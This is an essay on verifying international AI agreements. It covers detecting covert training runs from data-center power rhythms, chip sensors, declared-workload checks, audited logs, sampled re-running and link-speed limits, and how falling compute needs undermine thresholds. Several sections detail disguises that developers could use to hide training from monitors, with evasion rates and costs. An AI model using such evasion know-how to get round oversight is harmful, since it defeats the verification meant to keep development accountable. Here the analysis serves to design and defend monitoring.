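Their advice about worst cases fits the test ban well. One secret underground test would hardly have changed the balance of power, and a series would have given monitors several chances to detect the testing. The advice is harder to apply to a licence meant to prevent superintelligence, because one missed run could defeat that purpose, and a government cannot dismiss even a 10% chance of that as worst-case thinking.

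But McNamara's comparison still applies. Suppose an agreement would give a government a 60% chance of detecting a secret training run, and the government refuses to sign for anything less than 95%. Refusing leaves its rival free to train whatever it likes, and the government has to rely on its own intelligence gathering to find out. Insisting on 95% makes sense only if it leads to a better agreement, or if signing would make the government less vigilant.

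### Evidence still has to come from somewhere

Those who put observability first reply that governments cannot enforce a rule without knowing who has broken it. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, consider an arms control agreement only as strong as the ability to verify compliance with it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that states might agree on rules for AI and still find a treaty infeasible because they could not verify compliance.

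Biological weapons support this reply, because governments had enough political will to ban them, but that did nothing to reveal the Soviet Union's breach. Governments agreed to the ban in 1972 without creating an inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped bring the treaty into force and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Western governments had suspicions but could not prove the scale of the program until defectors described it, and Russia admitted to it only in 1992.

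Monitoring can be useful even when it fails to prevent violations. Russia has broken several arms control agreements, but the American Academy of Arts & Sciences argues that American verification and timely responses helped keep it from gaining a clear military advantage.

Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* goes further and claims that nuclear agreements were impossible until someone had built the technology to verify them. This claim fits the missile limits of the 1970s fairly well, but it doesn't explain why governments waited until 1996 for a complete test ban that they could have monitored much earlier.

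The earlier formula for deterrence, p × q, covers both sides of this dispute because it multiplies the chance of detection by the chance that a government acts on it. A determined government that can detect almost nothing therefore deters no better than a well-informed one that rarely acts.

A government determined to act on poor evidence can also punish the wrong country. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. Under an AI agreement, a government that could not tell a secret training run from ordinary computing might bomb a data center whose operators had broken no rule.

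## Whether an observer can tell training from other computing

An overseer who knows where a data center is and how many chips it holds still has to find out whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. That requires evidence from inside the site, which can come from its power supply, its chips, its owner's records or the cables between its machines.

### Why the power rises and falls

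In conventional training, thousands of chips compute adjustments to the model and then exchange them, all in step with one another. Each cycle takes about a second. The exchange takes up between a fifth and almost half of that time and uses about 30% less power than the computing. At a site that draws 150 MW, power would therefore drop by about 45 MW and recover roughly once a second.

Serving users doesn't produce the steady rhythm that training does. Requests arrive at random, and the software continually adds new ones to the batch and removes finished ones. Different groups of chips also serve different users, so their work doesn't need to be synchronized.

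When many machines vary their power use independently, the changes mostly cancel. If 10,000 servers each change their power use by 1 kilowatt, the total changes by 10,000 kilowatts when they all do so at the same time, but typically by about √10,000 × 1 = 100 kilowatts when they do so independently. A large training run is therefore hard to mistake for random activity, as long as its chips raise and lower their power use together.

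### Following the rhythm with a power meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could pick up this rhythm. They simulated five-minute recordings of a whole data center's power use. In half of them, one large training run used 90% of the computing power, and in the other half that share went to serving users. Eight smaller training jobs used the remaining 10% in every recording, so the detector could not succeed just by finding some training.

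The rhythm is hard to follow because it drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The researchers therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves:

1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
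2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power varies at each of 23 rhythms, from about one cycle every three seconds to almost two a second.
3. Find the path through the pieces that follows the strongest rhythm, with a penalty whenever it jumps from one rhythm to another.
4. Flag the recording if the path's average score is above a threshold that only 1% of recordings without the large run exceed.

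A training run that gradually speeds up or slows down still scores high because the path can follow the change, while random variation scores low because its strongest rhythm keeps changing abruptly. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method detected every run with moderate drift and 96% of those with the largest drift tested.

The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An ordinary electricity meter that records the total every 15 minutes would be useless for this.

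### What it costs to hide the rhythm

An operator can disturb the rhythm on purpose. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and at 43 of these the tracker still detected at least 95% of recordings. One disguise made training take about 2.6 times as long and still hid only 24% of them. Two others worked much better over five minutes, but less well over a day:

| | Cheaper disguise | More expensive disguise |
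|---|---|---|
| Extra computation needed | 93% | 267% |
| Five-minute recordings missed | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |

The disguise that slows training less is also the more effective one, so an overseer has to plan for it. It would lengthen a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s from 29 days to about 56, giving the overseer about four more weeks to detect the run. An 87% chance of detection would also exceed the 77% needed in the earlier example to deter a state that expects lasting dominance.

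That comparison may make the method look better than it is, because the 87% is an average over runs with different rhythms. The undetected runs were concentrated in one part of the range of rhythms, so an operator who knew this could evade detection more often than the average suggests. The cost figures are also uncertain. They come from training a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and further tuning cut the cost of the cheaper disguise to 81%.

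### What nobody has tested at a real site

All the power recordings in this study were simulated. The training simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the serving simulation themselves and have not checked it against real data. Companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. If real serving has a stronger rhythm than simulated serving, the false alarm rate will be higher than 1%.

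Other kinds of computing can have the same rhythm as training. The researchers simulated five loads that train no model, including ordinary scientific computing with a regular cycle, and their detectors flagged each in at least 97% of recordings. Some legitimate AI services, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, might look similar. When a detector finds a rhythm, someone still has to find out what is causing it.

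Large batteries could also flatten the load before it reaches the meter. Data centers may install them anyway, because grid operators dislike rapid swings in demand. An inspector could respond by putting a second meter between the batteries and the chips. The researchers did not simulate this. They also did not simulate training in which groups of chips work without waiting for one another, as in Google DeepMind's recent experiments.

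Under a licensing system, many sites would have permission for small training jobs, and some for a frontier run. A meter might show that a site is training, but not whether the job is the one its licence covers.

### Three false alarms a day

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute recordings:

288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9 false alarms a day

An overseer watching the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would get about 285 flagged recordings a day. Nobody could send inspectors to check each one, so a single flagged recording should not count as evidence of a violation.

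Counting alarms over a day is much more informative. If false alarms are independent, an innocent site will have ten or more alarms on fewer than one day in 1,000. A disguised run that triggers the detector in 27% of recordings will cause about 78 alarms a day. An overseer could therefore ignore a site with three alarms and question the owner of one with 30.

Kimpson and colleagues use a method that does not have to wait until the end of the day. For each recording, they calculate p, the share of innocent recordings that would score at least as high, and convert it into a factor:

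factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A recording with p = 0.01 gives a factor of 5, while an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 gives 0.7. The overseer multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five recordings in a row with p = 0.01 are enough, since 5⁵ = 3,125. If the recordings are independent, the product for an innocent site has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching 1,000, however long the overseer watches. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, the test raised three false alarms.

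Even after months, this test would miss 25 of the 200 runs with the cheaper disguise, because the product did not grow on average for those runs. Combining evidence also removes only random errors. A harmless job with a steady rhythm sets off the detector repeatedly, making the overseer more certain of the wrong answer. The overseer would therefore need a different kind of evidence before accusing anyone.

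### Sensors closer to the chip

Two other studies measured real chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cables that power a single Nvidia H200. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the counters that Nvidia builds into its chips. Both teams used labelled examples to teach software to recognize training.

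| | Probe on the power cables | Chip's own counters |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Current, 10 million times a second | Nine measures, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second |
| Tested on | One chip, 17 AI models | Nine types of chip, 162 kinds of work |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 98.2% |
| Detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguise | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 43–87% |
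| Can the operator forge the readings? | Not if the probe is secure | Yes, without new protective hardware |

The small difference in accuracy means little, since the teams tested different chips and workloads. Their results on disguised training are more useful. Both teams found that a new disguise often works at first but stops working once the software has been given examples of it. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, the software caught every disguise it had been given examples of. It did worst when the person hiding the training could study the detector beforehand, which a government might manage by spying on the inspectors.

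Disguise made training much less efficient here too. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods cut training speed by 28 to 69%, so the same run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

The counters and the probe differ mainly in who controls the readings. An operator who controls the software on a chip can falsify its counter readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that a reliable system would need a protected way to read the counters, a secure signature on the results and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. The probe avoids this problem because it belongs to the inspector, but the inspector needs physical access to each chip and probably a permanent presence at the site. A site with 100,000 chips might need 100,000 probes, unless inspectors checked only a sample.

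### Comparing a chip with what its owner declared

An inspector might not need to recognize training if the owner declares what each chip is for, because the inspector could then check whether the chip is doing anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November, again with a probe on one H200. The software learned only what the declared work looked like: reading users' prompts, writing answers and sitting idle.

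It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained hidden training, including those with five kinds of disguise that were new to it. In a longer test it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip ran only one small model, and the test left out the disguise that had worked best in the two earlier studies.

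If every chip at a site with 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 270,000 false alarms a day. They would have to look for alarms on thousands of chips at once, which a large hidden run should cause and random errors should not.

This approach also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If an operator contaminates that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training, so the lack of an alert does not prove that no training is taking place. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, make them on several days and regularly test the monitor with training they arrange themselves. They would also need a new recording for every kind of work the owner adds. A busy cloud company might add new kinds so often that the method becomes impractical, but the experiment did not test this.

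### Logs of what the chips did

A log can give the overseer the name of the model, the size of the run and the identity of whoever ordered it, which a power meter cannot. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record each job's type of work, user, chips, chip-hours, data and, where relevant, model. The company would publish a summary, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

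Such entries can be compared directly with a compute threshold. One of their sample figures is 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, each of which does the work of about 2.5 H100s. At the rate assumed earlier, that comes to

96,000 × 2.5 × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Under the MIRI draft, a training run of that size would need approval in advance. An auditor could look for its permit.

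The auditor needs access to the company's database and, for some jobs, its code and training data. These reveal far more than power readings do, including research plans and customers' names. The company also writes the log itself, so it can leave a job out. Dean and Larsen do not consider their basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, and estimate that extra checks could reduce the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks.

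Chips could instead write and sign their own logs, which would be much harder to falsify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates this as the most transparent option but lists severe security problems, because a government would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or altered. Older chips might need to be replaced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the underlying technology needs more research and development before regulators can rely on it. Companies could start keeping Dean and Larsen's records now, but logs that a rival state would trust are probably years away.

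### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can test a log by repeating some of the work it records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would collect the evidence for this. The device relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash.

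1. Devices on every cable into and out of the data center calculate hashes of the traffic and send them to the inspectors.
2. The company keeps the traffic itself.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. The company puts the data into a secure computing facility, which repeats the work and reports whether the results match.

The sample can be small. If the company has misreported one record in 1,000 and inspectors check 3,200, their chance of finding at least one false record is

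1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

The number of checks needed is 3,200 whether the site handles a million records or a billion. But the hashes cover only data that crosses the site's boundary. A hidden training run that sends nothing out leaves no false record to find, although its owner cannot use the model elsewhere until the model leaves the building.

Inspectors can narrow this gap by adding up chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million. If inspectors can account for 95% of the site's hours, the remaining 3.6 million are far too few for such a run but enough for five runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training.

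A power meter can help check claims that chips were idle, but it is a poor measure of how much they computed, because the energy needed per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much work an operator could hide, as a percentage of the most the machine can do in the declared number format. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, it found that power readings alone could leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. With re-running and the strictest other conditions considered, the limit fell to 5.9%. If that carried over to 100,000 H100s, the hidden work would need about 200 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only two days to reach 10²⁴.

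Re-running needs guarded cables, stored data and a secure facility that both sides trust. An advantage is that it could reveal very little, perhaps only whether a sampled record matches. The technology is further along for small jobs than for frontier ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a research system that repeats selected parts of a fine-tuning job in a protected environment. Cankaya and colleagues' device is still a design, though they expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed re-running, power sensors and related methods at a workshop in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

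Mismatches will also occur when nobody has cheated. Chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, and hardware and software sometimes fail. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every such error as a violation. If they excused every error, a cheater could blame the equipment. The draft proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each of which gives inspectors more information, until they find either technical error or deliberate cheating.

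### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of watching for it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of about 100 chips. The chips in each group would have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the site.

This works because answers are much smaller than training updates. Suppose a group sends users 100,000 tokens a second over a link that carries 100 million bits a second. At 32 bits per token, the text uses about 3% of the link. A single exchange of updates in conventional training of a model with 671 billion parameters would take about five days over the same link, by the calculation used earlier for a home connection.

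Scher and Thiergart think such limits might make large training runs about 100 times slower. At that rate, a 29-day run would take eight years.

Inspectors would need to examine the cables and network equipment, then keep them under guard. They would learn how the site is wired but would not have to see any code, models or users' questions. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would be enough, which would make this method closer to ready than logs signed by the chips. Owners could no longer switch the same chips between serving and training.

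A licensing body could use that restriction by allowing fast links at a site only during an approved run. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the developer trained the approved model and stopped on time.

Developers are learning to train with less communication, which weakens limits on link speed. A limit that stops only conventional training would not have stopped the Covenant run, whose participants worked over ordinary internet connections. Inspectors would have to set the limit much lower and keep lowering it as methods improve, and eventually it would interfere with serving users.

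## Whether large-scale computing will keep marking the activity to be licensed

Even a complete record of every chip's work would show inspectors only how much computation a developer used. Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

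On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some took far less. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, so some very capable models may fall outside it, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes. Anthropic supported that law, but since June it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

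### Better methods and better data

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by choosing a level of ability, finding the models that reached it with the least computation at different dates, and calculating how fast that minimum fell. For some time the standard estimate was a threefold reduction a year, from a 2024 study of pre-training, but most newer estimates are higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year using a statistical model, and about tenfold using direct comparisons between models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a rate that would halve the requirement every two months. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho puts the overall rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that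 it lies between twofold and 50-fold.

The range is wide because companies rarely publish how much computation they use, and a single pair of models can distort a trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that pace lasted a year, the computation needed to match a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

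Much of the gain may come from better data, including text written by other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. Somebody still had to train the larger model first, so a licensing body might oversee that run and miss the much smaller run used to train the imitator.

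### More efficient chips

With better chips, a training run with the same number of operations needs fewer chips, less money and less electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an older estimate that computation per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5-fold. Performance per watt, which matters more for detection by satellite, has been rising about 1.6-fold a year.

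When chips improve, regulators therefore have to revise a threshold that counts chips or megawatts, but not one set in FLOP. Under either kind of threshold, overseers have to detect smaller buildings.

### Further training and longer use

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model pre-trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tuning would typically take less than 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban further training. A hundred H100s, which fit in a shipping container, could perform 10²³ FLOP in about 29 days.

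Companies also use post-training on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Post-training taught early reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, which improved their results on some science and mathematics tests as much as using about ten times the training computation would have. Too little data is public to calculate a reliable yearly rate of improvement from post-training. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold, without explaining it.

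A finished model can also do better if it spends more computation on each question, for example by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that existing threshold rules all apply to training and none to this later use. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found from five tests of mathematics, science and games that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continues, in two years the same budget will buy 169 (13²) times as many answers of the same quality.

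*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs on thousands of chips at once, overseers may be able to watch the large sites where this would happen. But if a model is dangerous on a few chips, overseers would have to watch sites that nobody can reliably find.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or retrain the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists six of the top ten models on a public leaderboard as closed, leaving four with downloadable weights. Published models are therefore close enough to the best ones to matter for licensing.

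A person who downloads an open-weight model skips training, the stage that needs a large data center. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, no inspector can confirm that every copy has been deleted.

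A licence to train would therefore have to set conditions on release, or the developer would need separate approval before publishing anything. Otherwise, even if an overseer inspected the entire training run, the developer could still release the model for anyone to modify.

### From 100,000 chips to 1,000

Suppose that a certain ability takes a run on 100,000 H100s today. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor r every year and the run takes equally long, the number of chips needed after t years is

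100,000 ÷ rᵗ

At the older rate of threefold a year, the number of chips needed falls from about 100,000 to 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. It drops below 10,000, roughly the size of the smallest site that satellites are known to find reliably, after about 25 months, or after 12 months at Ho's rate.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | After one year | After two years | After four years | Reaches 10,000 chips after |
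|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 50,000 | 25,000 | 6,250 | 40 months |
| 3× (2024 estimate) | 33,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 | 25 months |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 12 months |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 2,000 | 40 | less than 1 | 7 months |

The four-year figures show the risk of extrapolating too far, since nobody knows whether a run on ten chips, let alone less than one, could ever produce a frontier model's abilities. The two-year figures are more credible. Even if the number of chips needed fell only threefold a year, after two years they would almost fit in a site that satellites might miss.

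Better chips bring the date closer, because satellites detect cooling equipment, which depends on power use rather than FLOP. At the older rate, the computing needed for the same ability falls threefold a year. If performance per watt also keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, the power needed falls 4.8-fold a year, and a tenfold fall takes about 18 months instead of 25. At Ho's rate, it takes ten months.

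The overseer's problem then starts to resemble that of drug agencies dealing with synthetic opioids made in small laboratories. Unlike drug controls, however, an AI agreement could itself slow the decline in the computing needed for training, because researchers need chips to test new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that restricting computation may slow progress in algorithms for this reason.

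A model cited by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives an idea of how much:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (computation for research)⁰·⁴⁵

If an agreement cut research computation to a tenth and left the number of researchers unchanged, progress would continue at 0.1⁰·⁴⁵, or about 35%, of its former speed. A tenfold yearly gain would become about 2.3-fold, and the requirement would take nearly three years, rather than one, to fall to 10,000 chips. These exponents are one way of modelling research, and AI systems that do research would add to the labour in the formula, which could partly offset the cut in computation.

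Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Such research is harder to observe than a data center. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed nearly the opposite in its Plan A, under which the United States and China would agree to make research transparent and allow training only in audited clusters. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to make shared methods dangerous.

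### Why the largest developers may stay ahead

So far the example has followed one fixed ability. Developers with the most chips can use the better methods too, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the result the "performance effect". Suppose one company has a million H100s and another has 10,000. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, they can do what would previously have taken 10 million and 100,000 H100s. The larger company still has a hundred times as much computing power, and will probably have the better model.

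Some methods even widen the gap between large and small training runs, because they help large runs more. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for a model design that multiplies the efficiency of a 10²⁰ FLOP run by 1.1 and that of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by four.

Experimental evidence supports the same pattern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain because the experiments were tiny and the paper extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude to runs of 10²³ FLOP.

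Developers have also kept increasing the computation used in their largest training runs, by about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continued, and a frontier run uses 100,000 H100s today, a frontier run of the same length in two years would need 2.5 million. By then, at Ho's rate, matching today's model would take only about 1,000. Frontier training would be easier to see than it is now, but training a model that matches today's frontier would be very hard to detect.

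The growth in computing power used for single training runs may not last. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If single runs grew fivefold a year, each year's largest run would need roughly twice the share of the world's chips that the previous year's did.

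McCandlish's disclosure is harder to reconcile with this argument. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 could have been trained on 32,000 H100s running for 90 days, or about 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A reply to backslashN noted that McCandlish wrote "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Even so, the link between the largest sites and the most capable models is no longer as close as the argument assumes.

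A company's total computing is still a useful indicator of whether it is at the frontier. A company whose final training run is modest may have used far more chips on the experiments that made the run possible and on serving paying customers. An overseer looking for leading developers could therefore monitor companies' total computing as well as the size of each run.

This would be less useful against a secret project that learned its methods from others, because such a project could skip many of the experiments. In Gan's model, the trailing country gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances. That share follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it.

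### Fixed ability or moving frontier

Whether a licence still works as computing requirements fall depends on its purpose. If a government wants the most advanced developers of any year to test their models and take precautions, it needs to find only those developers, and older abilities can spread without defeating that purpose.

Other rules target a fixed level of ability, such as being able to give a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. The performance effect does not reduce this danger, because an unlicensed developer needs to reach only that level, even if better models exist elsewhere.

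A ban on superintelligence is also a rule of this second kind. It may start with a wide margin, because nobody has yet trained such a model and the computation it would need is unknown. But the time available to respond to a secret project shrinks as chips accumulate, so in Gan's example both countries would choose to keep a pause for only about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months.

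### What overseers would have to see

Regulators can keep a threshold fixed, lower it as methods improve, or tie it to the largest current runs. The table starts each version at 10²⁶ FLOP and gives its value two years later, along with the number of H100s that could complete a run of that size in 90 days.

| Threshold | After two years | H100s needed | Unlicensed runs it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
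| Fixed | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | Models well beyond today's frontier |
| Falling 3× a year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | Models beyond today's frontier, if methods improve faster than 3× |
| Falling 10× a year | 10²⁴ | 320 | Only models below today's level, if methods improve 10× |
| Rising 5× a year with the frontier | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 810,000 | Everything well behind the leaders |

A fixed threshold is the simplest to enforce because overseers can keep looking for runs of the same size, although better chips will gradually shrink the buildings needed for them. But the same amount of computing will achieve more over time. At Ho's rate, a run of just under 10²⁶ operations two years from now would achieve as much as one of 10²⁸ today.

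A threshold that falls over time keeps marking roughly the same level of AI ability, but overseers soon have to find hidden sites of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, the task that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first. The rule also covers more companies and universities, which raises the cost of inspections.

Regulators would have to revise the threshold often. If methods improve tenfold a year, a threshold reviewed annually can be ten times too high just before each review; with quarterly reviews, the error stays below twofold. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without full approval from the European Parliament, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as a model. Rival governments might find it harder to give an international body the same freedom, because every reduction would bring more of their own sites under inspection.

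Anthropic's recommended cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset about two years of progress at the older rate, or one year at Ho's. The MIRI draft sets its ban at 10²⁴, the level a 10²⁶ threshold would reach after two years of tenfold annual cuts. This gives it some margin, but inspectors would have to look for small sites from the first day.

Under a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest run of the past year, overseers could concentrate on a few enormous sites. But they would need to know the size of that largest run, which AI companies usually keep secret. A company could exaggerate its figure to raise the threshold for everyone else, so inspectors would need to check it. Governments could combine a relative threshold for safety testing with a low threshold that falls over time for prohibited abilities, but enforcing the second would still require finding small sites.

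Daley thinks training computation is a defensible measure for now but not "a permanent proxy". McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much they speed up AI research. A rule based on those criteria would be closer to the actual concern, but overseers would need access to the models themselves.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, a shared limit on pre-training loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before post-training. The limit would hold until developers could monitor and understand their models well enough, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, and Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its loss and capability data going back to the first Claude.

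A loss limit would account for better algorithms automatically, because a more efficient run reaches it with less computation. It would miss gains from post-training and longer use. Inspectors would also have to test the model on text they trusted the developer not to have trained on. A developer at an undeclared site would not submit its model for testing, so overseers would still have to find the site first.
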